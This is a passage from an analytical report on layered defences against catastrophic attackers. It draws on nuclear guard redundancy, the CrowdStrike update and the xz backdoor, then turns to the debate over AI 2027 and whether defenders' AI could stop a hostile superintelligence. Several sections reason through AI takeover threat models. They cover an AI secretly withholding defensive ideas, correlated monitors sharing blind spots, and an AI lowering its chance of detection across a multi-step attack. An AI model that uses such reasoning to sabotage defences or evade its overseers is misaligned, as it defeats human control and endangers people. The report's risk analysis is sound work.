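The first is that an extra component can bring down everything else. In Sagan's example, a second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are destructive. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing (unrealistically high, but it makes the pattern easy to see), the chance of losing the aircraft would be 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Two engines would be safest, and three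 would be worse than one. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the engine fire is a guard who secretly works for the terrorists. If each guard had a 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance of employing at least one would be 3% with three guards and nearly 10% with ten.

Sagan's second reason is that people take less care when they know somebody else is also watching. His third is that they take more risks when they believe a backup will save them. He thinks this helps explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would affect the first seal. Four managers at the company that made the booster initially wanted to postpone, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal.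 Both seals stiffened in the cold and failed.

Other writers blame the Challenger disaster on pressure to launch or on NASA's procedures, and the three explanations are compatible. The case still shows why a shared cause of failure is dangerous, because the managers treated the second seal as a reason to launch in conditions that neither seal could withstand.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepts that Sagan's effects exist but doubts that they are strong enough to make extra guards harmful. In Sagan's model of carelessness, one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. Two guards would be best, with an 84% chance between them, and six would be useless. Bunn changes only one assumption, so that each new guard lowers everyone's chance by 15% of its current value. Five guards then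 have about a 92% chance of stopping an attack, and adding more lowers that chance only slowly. If the reduction is only 5%, a large force is almost certain to stop the attack.

Bunn adds that more guards can have advantages that Sagan's model leaves out. A larger force can require two people to be present for every critical task, and one traitor among 20 matters less than one among five. Guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away, while a larger force might stay and fight.

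Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thinks that Sagan overemphasised the dangers. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three effects, but a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. Nobody has published measurements of how guards' effectiveness changes with their number. Bunn suggests collecting them from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold. Until those measurements exist, Sagan's argument is a good reason to check for shared causes of failure before adding a layer, but it gives little reason to expect that another layer will usually do harm.

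Bunn's other criticism, which applies to every percentage in this kind of argument, is that it makes no sense to call a defence "90% effective" without saying against whom. A guard force that reliably defeats three attackers may be helpless against ten. American regulators therefore specify the attack that each kind of nuclear site must be able to defeat, called the *design basis threat*. In 2003 they raised the threat for power plants, but reportedly to something far smaller than the four teams that struck on 11 September. Bunn calls the choice inevitably political, because it decides how much operators must pay and how much risk everyone else must accept. He also warns that intelligent attackers may think of a strategy the designers did not. No site's design basis threat is a superintelligence, so its test results are little evidence of how it would fare against one.

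### The CrowdStrike update

Sometimes a protective layer causes an accident without any attacker. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, nearly causing a meltdown. *Beyond Normal Accidents* cites this as a case in which a safety device directly caused the accident.

A much larger case came in July 2024, when CrowdStrike, an American company that sells software that watches computers for signs of an attack, sent its customers a faulty update. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks around the world, according to Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?* These organisations had little in common except the software meant to protect them. Such software needs deep access to the computer and frequent updates to catch attackers,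 which is also why one mistake could do so much damage so quickly.

Attackers have deliberately spread malware through software updates. Torchbearer Community describes how the NotPetya worm started with one compromised update in Ukraine in 2017 and spread worldwide, crippling large companies and causing an estimated $10 billion in damage. An adversary that took over a widely used security product would not only get past one layer but also gain privileged access to every machine the product guards.

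Brooker (2019), an engineer who builds computer systems that have backup parts, gives four rules for when redundancy helps. The added complexity must not cause more failures than the redundancy prevents. The system must be able to keep running in a reduced state, detect which of its parts are working, and return to full strength afterwards. In the CrowdStrike incident, the computers failed the second rule because they crashed instead of running without the faulty software.

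But if computers keep working when their security software fails, an attacker can get in by making the software fail. If they stop working, an attacker who only wants to cause disruption can shut down a hospital the same way. Defenders have to decide which is worse, and the answer may differ between a hospital and a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens.

### Do AI safety methods fail together?

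AI companies increasingly describe their safety work as layered. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both endorsed this approach, known as defence in depth. They agree that no single method is reliable enough, but they ask whether the available methods would fail under the same conditions.

They used existing research to judge which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven methods. Three of the cheapest methods train an AI on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or on examples labelled by a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and two share a sixth, because they are variations on one standard way of building an AI. Methods that depart further from it share fewer weaknesses, but companies have less reason to adopt them because they would cost more or produce a less useful AI.

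One of the five shared conditions is a very large or sudden increase in what the AI can do. For example, people can't accurately rate work they don't understand, and a weak supervisor may be of little use if the next AI is far more capable than it is. Layers made from these methods could therefore work well for years and then all fail at about the same time, when a much more capable AI arrives.

Dung and Mai rightly call their analysis exploratory. Their table shows whether a condition could defeat a method, but not how likely that is, and two methods with the same weakness might still fail at different times. Other experts might fill in some entries differently. But it is easier to verify that the methods share a dependence on one way of building AI, and that is enough to make fully independent failures implausible.

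A method's value depends on what else is in place. Suppose an existing layer fails 10% of the time. One possible second layer fails only 5% of the time, but four-fifths of its failures occur when the first layer has also failed, so together they fail 4% of the time. Another option fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first layer, so that pair fails only 2% of the time. The second option halves the rate of joint failure even though it fails four times as often on its own.

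### When the attacker has to stay hidden

Torchbearer Community repeats the familiar argument that a defender has to secure every way in, while an attacker needs only one.

That fairly describes an attacker who can fail without consequences, but it is misleading about one who must avoid notice, because a single mistake may end the whole plan. If an attack takes 20 steps and defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each one, it stays hidden only about 36% of the time, as with the plan whose 20 helpers might each go to the police.

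Each of the 20 checks misses 95% of what it looks for, but an attacker has to evade all of them, so together they expose the attacker nearly two-thirds of the time.

Detection also makes failed attempts risky for the attacker. The attacker with a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt had a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts when failures had no consequences. If each failure instead carries a 10% chance of being caught and stopped for good, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 1%, even with unlimited attempts. This may be the best argument for individually weak layers. They don't need to stop every attack if they make it likely that somebody will notice a failed one and act on it.

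A backdoor discovered in 2024 shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. The attacker spent years winning the trust of the volunteers who maintained xz Utils, a small piece of software on which much of the internet relies, and then added the backdoor. An engineer found it by investigating why logging in to a computer took a fraction of a second longer than it should. The attacker had succeeded at nearly every step and was exposed by that one slight delay. But Torchbearer Community says the engineer caught it almost by accident, and a similar backdoor that nobody noticed would not appear in any list of examples.

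The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, and they may not be. For example, if 20 alarms all report to one computer, an attacker who controls that computer can silence all of them. If there is a 30% chance that the defenders' monitoring can't detect any step of the attacker's method, the overall chance of staying hidden through all 20 steps rises from 36% to about 55%.

A highly capable adversary should be better at avoiding detection too. If it reduced the chance of detection at each step from 5% to 1%, a 20-step attack would stay hidden about 82% of the time. It might also find a plan with fewer steps. At the same 1% chance per step, a five-step attack would stay hidden about 95% of the time.

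AI is already getting better at carrying out long attacks. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. A model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed about 96.3% of the time at each step to complete the attack 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to complete it 60% of the time. A long sequence of obstacles is therefore a weak defence by itself against an attacker that rarely fails at any of them.

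These counts measure whether the AI finished an attack, not whether it went unnoticed. If defenders had a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the attack at each of its 32 steps, an AI that would otherwise finish 60% of the time would succeed about 12% of the time. If the AI could reduce that chance to 1%, it would succeed about 43% of the time.

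## What changes if the defenders have AI of similar strength?

So far, this report has mostly assumed that the attacker becomes more capable while the defenders stay the same. But AI that can find flaws, design weapons and plan long attacks could also repair software, design vaccines and watch for intruders. A hostile superintelligence might achieve much less against people who had an AI almost as good.

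### A scenario in which only one side improves

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. In one of its endings, companies race to build more capable systems without learning how to make them loyal to anyone, and an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

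Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He sets aside whether AI will advance that fast and whether it would be dangerous by default. He objects that in the scenario, the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

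This is a fair criticism of the story, but it assumes that there is a second-strongest AI and that it works for people.

### Can defences multiply fast enough to stop a pandemic?

Buterin's most specific claim is about airborne disease. The *reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of people an infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. An outbreak grows while each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if defences keep that average below 1.

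Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and modestly stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together these make 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, so

reproduction number with defences = R₀ / 18

Defences like these would cut the spread of a disease with an R₀ of 15 to about 0.8 new infections per case, so it would die out, but a disease with an R₀ of 40 would still cause about 2.2 and keep spreading. Buterin says such defences would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, whose usually quoted R₀ range includes 15. But an attacker might be able to design a pathogen more contagious than any natural one.

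The three factors are assumptions, and Buterin cites no measurements for them. He also thinks they are far from the best that technology could do. Multiplying them assumes that each measure keeps its full effect when the others are in place, and that all three work everywhere. The school trials of ultraviolet lamps were disappointing largely because children also met elsewhere. If the measures cover only a share c of the occasions on which people could infect each other, and the rest have no protection, then

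reproduction number with defences = R₀ × (1 − c + c / 18)

At 90% coverage, a disease with an R₀ of 15 would still have a reproduction number of 2.25. Coverage would have to reach almost 99% to stop it. That would mean protecting nearly every home, bus and workplace, which is much harder than inventing a good filter.

An attacker could also design a pathogen to evade one of the measures. If the tests couldn't detect it, the other two measures would cut transmission only by a factor of 6, lowering an R₀ of 15 to 2.5. Buterin concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he doubts either could give an AI a sudden, clean victory.

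Even defences that fail to stop an outbreak can slow it greatly. If one infected person starts an outbreak with an R₀ of 40, the fifth round of infections reaches more than 100 million people. With Buterin's defences, it reaches about 54 people. People would then have much longer to notice the disease and isolate themselves, unless the attacker released it in thousands of places at once.

### Would a likely failure deter an attack?

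Buterin doesn't claim that such defences would save everyone, and he thinks an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Let s be the value of that position as a share of what complete victory would be worth, and suppose that a failed attack costs the AI everything. Attacking is then worthwhile only if

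chance of success > s

An AI that already has 80% of what it wants would need a better than 80% chance of success before attacking was worthwhile. Defences that cut its chance from 95% to 70% would deter it, even though an attack would still probably succeed.

However, an AI that expects people to shut it down has little to lose by attacking. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) argue that such an AI might prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. If its current position is worth only 5% as much as victory, even a 10% chance of success is worth taking. They add that an AI might also attack because it is overconfident or has misunderstood its situation.

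Deterrence should therefore work best against an AI like Consensus-1, which already has power and loses little by waiting. An AI that has just escaped from a laboratory would be harder to deter, but it would also be easier to defeat because it would have had less time to gather resources.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his story, which he says he and his co-authors were under pressure to keep short and simple. But he still thinks the outlook would be grim if a company and the American government trusted a deceptive superintelligence, because it would be both more skilled than its opponents and in a stronger position.

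### Software, persuasion and armies

Air filters are of little use if an attacker can switch them off or persuade people not to install them. Buterin therefore names three preconditions for his defences:

- Local authorities run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control them all.
- Consensus-1 can't hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

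He thinks local control could increase or decrease, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. They might all come to depend on one company's software, or combine local and open-source technology.

He is more optimistic about hacking. He grants that an attacker would find many flaws if no one else had a superintelligent tool for finding them. But if developers had similar tools, they could find the flaws before releasing the code. He expects flaws to persist where people can't state exactly what they want from a program, and in software where security isn't critical. He doesn't think either problem would let an attacker take over the systems that keep people alive.

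Buterin also argues that if the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, can't produce code without such flaws, we should reconsider how powerful superintelligence really is. This is a good argument only if the copies are trying to protect people. His other evidence, a falling trend in flaws per thousand lines of code, deserves little weight because it comes from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. Mozilla's later work on Firefox supports his view better. Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* reports that he renewed the argument after Claude Mythos appeared, with AI-assisted formal verification as a main tool.

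To counter manipulation, Buterin wants people to have loyal AI that runs on their own devices, so that a superintelligent persuader would face a person helped by a slightly weaker superintelligence. Protecting everyone quickly would be very hard, but he thinks it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the crucial decisions. Taiwan already has an app that checks messages for scams on the user's phone, but that is little evidence of how well an AI assistant would protect people against a superintelligence. An assistant that was secretly disloyal would make things worse.

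Kokotajlo thinks meeting the three preconditions might prevent a sudden massacre but not a conquest. He argues that even if hackers couldn't disrupt France's power grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the world's two largest economies. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, replies that Buterin's first precondition might mean that no single AI commands even the American armed forces. Finnveden doubts that AI police could resist an AI army, but thinks the government might buy its military AI from several companies.

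Whether Buterin is right depends mostly on who controls the defenders' AI, how far it lags behind the attacker's, and how long the defences take to install.

### Who would build the defences?

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objects that in the AI 2027 scenario every defensive technology would come from AI, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a filter or vaccine threatened the coalition's plan, those AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Buterin's argument depends on power being much more widely spread than the scenario predicts.

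Demski doubts that even hundreds of AI companies would be enough, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a related point about banks. If many AI monitors are built on the same underlying model, they share a blind spot. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. When the errors of N monitors have a correlation of r with one another, averaging their readings is only as good as averaging

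N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred monitors are worth about 3.3 independent monitors, and a million are worth hardly any more.

Kokotajlo applies the same objection to Buterin's loyal assistants. In the scenario's race ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal until it is too late. The Chinese company's AI is nearly as strong as the American one, but it is also disloyal, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway.

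Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, thinks sabotage would be risky for the AI. Staff at OpenBrain, the scenario's leading American company, don't want to die, so they would have reason to check for it. They could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be evidence that it was holding back. The staff could then train it to stop holding back, which might also remove its hostile goals.

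Kokotajlo replies that people wouldn't agree on what the evidence meant. He compares OpenBrain's staff to the public today. Many people don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, and outside experts could list reforms that would help prevent it. If OpenAI adopted none of the ten best, he says, most people still wouldn't conclude that it was evil. Similarly, a hostile AI could work on many impressive defences while neglecting the few that would stop it.

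Both of them could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the staff begin with a 10% suspicion that the AI is hostile, and that an honest AI would miss any given good idea 30% of the time and a saboteur 90% of the time. One missed idea should raise their suspicion only to 25%, which is unlikely to make a company shut down its most valuable product. Three missed ideas, if independent, should raise it to 75%. Davidson's test would therefore work if people repeated it and acted on the results, but an AI that needed to suppress only one idea would probably get away with it.

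Finnveden points out that OpenBrain's staff have much more power over their AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agrees that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he expects the leaders to trust it and only a few junior employees to worry. Davidson admits that a real company probably wouldn't make this much effort and that he doesn't know how much it would help. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI in time, and warns that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent.

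Much depends on whether people can check a defence without trusting the AI that designed it. One commenter, Viliam, imagines a superintelligence that invents a virus and then sells filters that stop every virus except that one. This would be hard with an air filter, because filters don't recognise particular viruses and anyone with a particle counter can test them. It would be much easier with a vaccine, or with a sensor that recognises viruses by their genetic sequence, because people can't test those against a virus they have never seen. An assistant that warns its owner about manipulation may be the hardest to check, because the owner relies on it to assess arguments they can't judge alone.

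Mathematical proofs could help defenders, because a small program can check a proof even if its source is untrustworthy. But another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, expects a superintelligence to exploit bugs in the proof checker or mislead people about what the proven tool does. The study of three verified systems found mistakes of both kinds, in the verification tools and in the specifications. People can reduce the danger by keeping the checker small and the specification simple, but a simple specification covers less.

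### How long a lead is too long?

Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could foil any particular takeover plan. But he fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy the weaker one had missed or find a way to sabotage its countermeasures.

The importance of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. In 2025 Buterin cited a trend in which the length of the tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a six-month lead amounts to less than one doubling. If AI took over the research and progress became ten times as fast, the same six months would include more than eight doublings, and the leader could complete tasks about 380 times as long as those its rival could complete. Task length is a crude measure of an AI's ability to win a conflict, but it shows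 how a lead of a few months could become decisive.

Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was improving itself. At least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, which he thinks is unlikely. He expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. The most careful company would then tend to fall behind, so the leader would be more likely to have a dangerous AI than a company chosen at random.

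Leads in 2026 have looked short. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but didn't release it to the public. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), written the following month, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable in capability, and that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. This is encouraging for Buterin, though repeating a result is easier than getting it first, and release dates may not show how long a company has had a model internally. It is also weak evidence about leads once AI does most of the research, by which time Kokotajlo expects the strongest companies to have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business.

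Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be fine, because both a takeover and the defences against it would require physical equipment that takes years to build. But, as with Sotos's vulnerability window, slowness helps only if the defenders finish first. If we start counting when the leading AI becomes able to plan an attack, that requires

lead + delay before starting + time to install < time to prepare the attack

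The following figures are invented.

| Attack | Time to prepare it | Attacker's lead | Delay before defenders start | Time to install defences | Are defenders ready in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot army | 48 months | 6 months | 6 months | 24 months | Yes, with 12 months to spare |
| Robot army | 48 months | 6 months | 24 months | 24 months | No, 6 months late |
| Engineered pathogen | 9 months | None | None | 24 months | No, 15 months late |

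Against a robot army, defenders could withstand the six-month lead if they started promptly. Against the pathogen, they would be too late even if their AI were as good as the attacker's, and only defences they had already installed would help. Davidson's point is therefore reassuring about attacks that need a lot of new equipment, but worrying about those that need very little.

Defences are often slow to install, even when they cost little. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) expect AI to favour defenders of software eventually. But they think there may be a few years of constant hacking first, because many cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems won't get fixes fast enough. An attacker looking for one chance to seize power might need only part of that time.

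Yudkowsky objects that people are slow to start building defences. Before reading Buterin's post, he asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions caused by chatbots. He adds that even after Covid-19, governments didn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in fast defences against the next pandemic.

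Yudkowsky's examples show that societies often prepare too late, but not that they always do. Mozilla used AI to search Firefox for security flaws without waiting for a disaster, and biologists proposed limits on mirror bacteria before anyone could make one. Mozilla could fix its own software alone, and the biologists were asking colleagues not to start a line of research. But fitting most of the world's buildings with clean air would require millions of owners to spend money on a danger they have never seen, which looks much more like Yudkowsky's examples. Buterin would reply that a world with superintelligence could do this cheaply and quickly, but somebody would still have to decide to do it in time.

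### Several powerful AIs

If no company gets far ahead, many people and organisations will have powerful AI, and some of those systems may be hostile. In Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that humanity could survive this. He compares a hostile superintelligence to North Korea, whose more than 50 nuclear bombs might have let it rule the world 200 years ago. Today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

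As a simplification, he measures intelligence by the computing power behind it. Society would be safe as long as defenders' computing power sufficiently outweighed attackers'. If defenders need k units of computing power to counter each unit that attackers use, the condition is

defenders' computing power > k × attackers' computing power

Barak includes a third category, ordinary business, which makes this condition harder to meet. Suppose attackers have 1% of the world's computing power, defenders have 9%, and companies use the remaining 90% for other things. Defenders can then keep up only if k is below 9. If k were 100, they would fall slightly short even if they took over all of the companies' computing power.

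Nobody knows k, and it probably differs greatly between kinds of attack. Barak argues that k can't be infinite, and that the largest attacks may be disproportionately difficult. He expects that if friendly AIs dominate, they will discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that building AI for defence may speed up its use for attack, which could raise k while defenders are still trying to gather enough resources to overcome it.

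North Korea is also a less comforting example than Barak suggests. Its government has kept its weapons despite decades of pressure from much richer countries. Those countries can contain it partly because they know where it is. An AI could copy itself onto computers in many countries, and stronger defenders might not know which computers to disconnect.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic about good AIs protecting people from bad ones. According to a catalogue summary of *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022), he gives several reasons why good artificial general intelligences (AGIs) might fail to stop others that had escaped human control. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and resources may be short. Defenders may also need to prevent anyone from creating a dangerous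 AI, which would require much more intrusive measures than guarding their own systems.

According to the summary, better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society seem unlikely to solve these problems. It lists three extreme alternatives, all of which it describes as unlikely to happen: forcibly preventing all AGI, building friendly AIs that don't accept human correction, or creating an enormous defence system after an AI has already caused a catastrophe.

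Barten and Martin describe how the law could hold friendly AIs back. An AI owned by a security company could protect its clients' computers but would have few rights outside them. An AI police force could act only within its own country and only after somebody had broken a law, so it might be powerless against an AI that gained control through lawful persuasion. The attacker could steal money, hack into data centres and blackmail people, while defenders would have lawful income, staff, public trust and the help of governments. It isn't obvious which side would have the advantage. Governments can also relax rules in an emergency, though they would have to recognise it first. Barak points to the restrictions they imposed during the Covid-19 pandemic.

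The number of AIs matters as well as their strength. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects that more and more AIs will become able to improve themselves unless somebody prevents it, even if people learn to make AIs obey their owners. The total risk would then grow with the number of systems, as it does with the number of biologists in Sotos's model. Herd told Barten and Martin that defences like theirs might help against AGI but would add only months or years of safety against superintelligence.

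*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) goes further and conjectures that one AI with an incentive to seize power could destabilise a world of several, so peace would probably require that no AI has such an incentive. The conjecture is unproven and concerns a very complicated situation. Barak would reply that human societies always contain people who would like to seize power, and that most of them never get close.

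Several hostile AIs might also work together. Finnveden thinks that if no superintelligence were friendly, they would probably overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't make a deal with people instead and inform on the rest. People can offer contracts and courts, while an AI plotting to break the law gives its partners reason to doubt its promises. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes using this advantage through a kind of company that would let AI agents own property and trade under the law. AIs that benefited from the arrangement would have reason to stop a rogue AI that threatened it, and courts could confiscate the assets of any AI that misbehaved.

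Such deals depend on people having something to offer and being willing to offer it. Finnveden thinks it less than 50% likely that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson replies that a modest offer from a few people might satisfy an AI that gained little from having more. Ruthenis thinks any deal with a superintelligence would be worthless because people couldn't enforce the deal once the superintelligence no longer needed them.

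Despite their disagreement, Buterin and Kokotajlo both worry about relying on one dominant AI and think more time would help. Buterin wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough that nobody gets far ahead, but without speeding up the most advanced research. Spreading them would reduce the leader's advantage but increase the number of systems that could go wrong.

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about how to use the time. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep", making everyone harder to attack, because a powerful AI could take over any central system built to hunt down threats. Kokotajlo supports this where it is practical, but he thinks the most powerful AIs must themselves be trustworthy, and he wants international control over their development. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible. That approach relies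 on the police being stronger than the murderers.

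## What is incomplete protection worth?

A defence that a superintelligence could get through may still be worth having, because there are other possible attackers. Its value depends on who attacks, how often, and how much damage each attacker would do.

As a made-up example, suppose 90% of attempts to cause a catastrophe come from small groups, 9% from states and 1% from an AI far more capable than its defenders. Suppose also that a set of patches works very well against the small groups, moderately well against the states and hardly at all against the AI.

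| Adversary | Share of attempts | Chance of success without patches | Chance of success with patches | Successes per 1,000 attempts, without and with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 90% | 5% | 0.5% | 45 → 4.5 |
| States | 9% | 20% | 12% | 18 → 10.8 |
| Far superior AI | 1% | 90% | 88% | 9 → 8.8 |
| All | 100% | 7.2% | 2.4% | 72 → 24.1 |

The patches prevent two thirds of all successful attacks, and a minister could truthfully announce that. But the AI is almost as dangerous as before, and its share of successful attacks has risen from an eighth to more than a third.

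The result changes again when we account for severity. Suppose a successful attack kills a million people if a small group carries it out, ten million if a state does, and all eight billion if the AI does. The patches then cut expected deaths per attempt from 72.2 million to 70.5 million, or by about 2%. Judged by deaths, they look like a waste of money, even though they prevent many attacks.

But 1.7 million fewer expected deaths per attempt is still a lot, and 1.6 million of them come from the two-percentage-point drop in the AI's chance of success. The patches' effect on human attackers accounts for only about 110,000. So if an AI's success would be that much worse than anyone else's, even a tiny reduction in its chance of success could justify a patch. Unfortunately, nobody could tell whether a patch had lowered that chance from 90% to 88% or left it unchanged.

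If no such AI ever appears, the same patches prevent about three quarters of successful attacks, and there is little to argue about.

### One attacker among thousands

Sotos's formula for the lifetime of a civilisation shows the same thing over time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) first used it to suggest why we have found no other civilisations in space. Under this formula, a quarter of civilisations would survive two median lifetimes, but only about one in 10^24 would survive 80.

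Small chances nearly add up, so there is a convenient approximation:

median lifetime ≈ 0.69 / (sum of everyone's yearly chances)

In Sotos's example, a civilisation with 3,000 molecular biologists has a median survival time of 231 years, and adding one more such biologist would shorten it by 28 days. He therefore argues that the world's first superintelligence might matter no more than the 3,001st biologist, provided it is no more likely than a biologist to end civilisation.

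The argument depends mostly on that proviso. The results are very different if the superintelligence has a 5% chance each year, the higher figure Sotos also considers.

| What defenders achieve | Median lifetime |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8 years |
| They stop all 3,000 people but don't affect the AI | 13.5 years |
| They halve everyone's yearly chance, including the AI's | About 26 years |
| They cut everyone's yearly chance by 90%, including the AI's | About 130 years |
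| Nobody builds the AI, and the 3,000 people remain | 231 years |

Perfect protection against people would add only nine months. Halving the AI's chance along with theirs would add 13 years.

Sotos nevertheless concludes that money should go first to making dangerous tools safer, and that worries about superintelligence are at most secondary. One of his reasons is that far more than 3,000 people may be able to end civilisation. If the number is 180,000, his estimate of how many people are experienced users of genetic techniques, the median is 3.8 years without the hostile AI and 3.0 years with it. He calls this a ceiling effect, because the risk from people is already so high that an AI can add little to it.

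The arithmetic is right, but it is an odd basis for setting priorities. The AI looks unimportant only because the calculation assumes that people will soon end civilisation anyway, so any success in restraining people would make the AI matter more. The figure of 180,000 also looks too high. If that many people had each posed a one-in-a-million yearly risk since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of reaching 2026.

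Another of Sotos's examples undercuts his argument. He counts 2,755 people and families with at least $1 billion, which is perhaps enough to pay for an engineered plague. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median time until one occurred would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15% chance per year, the median would fall to 4.2 years. A single very dangerous actor, whether a billionaire or a machine, can therefore pose more risk than thousands of mildly dangerous ones.

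His better reason is that limits on tools should restrain whoever holds the tools. If he is right, the relevant rows of the table are those in which the AI's chance also falls, and his programme is a good one. If the limits stop only people, the programme adds nine months. The formula can't settle this, because the user has to supply the AI's chance. A laboratory machine that physically can't make certain molecules might lower that chance, but a background check on the machine's buyers probably wouldn't.

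### The attackers who come first

People may also need patches before any superintelligence exists. Sotos points out that software much better than people at biology must arrive no later than superintelligence, because a superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly everything. People will probably have such software for some years before anyone has a superintelligence.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that those years will be dangerous. It disputes the idea that we should hurry to build a friendly superintelligence to protect us from engineered plagues. Even if AI models always refused to help terrorists, it says, AI would still speed up biology as a whole. If people would otherwise learn how to make an extinction-level pathogen within a hundred years, and AI packs a century of progress into a decade, somebody could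 have that knowledge by 2036.

According to the essay, only an AI in control of nearly everything could remove this danger completely. If such an AI arrives sooner, the dangerous period is shorter, but people have less time to make the AI trustworthy.

Readers of the essay objected that it assumes AI will speed up biology but not the institutions that manage biology. One pointed to Claude Mythos, the model Mozilla used on Firefox, and argued that defenders who get such a model slightly before attackers can fix everything it can find. This is a fair reply about software but a much weaker one about disease, as another reader conceded, because a company can send out a software fix in hours and nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. Sotos also expects attackers to keep the advantage in biology. A microbe can spread before anyone has a countermeasure, breaking a living body is easier than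 repairing it, and a medicine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe.

Suppose engineered pandemics pose a 1% yearly risk of ending civilisation for ten years, and then a superintelligence arrives that has a 50% chance of ending it. Civilisation's chance of surviving both is about 45%. Patches that halve the yearly pandemic risk but do nothing about the superintelligence would raise that chance to about 48%.

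If better AI safety work had already cut the danger from the superintelligence to 10%, the same patches would raise the chance of survival from 81% to 86%, nearly twice the gain. Surviving the first ten years is worth more when there is a good chance of surviving what follows. Progress in preventing a hostile superintelligence therefore makes protection against everyone else more valuable, so the two kinds of work compete less than they first appear to.

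### What a delay buys

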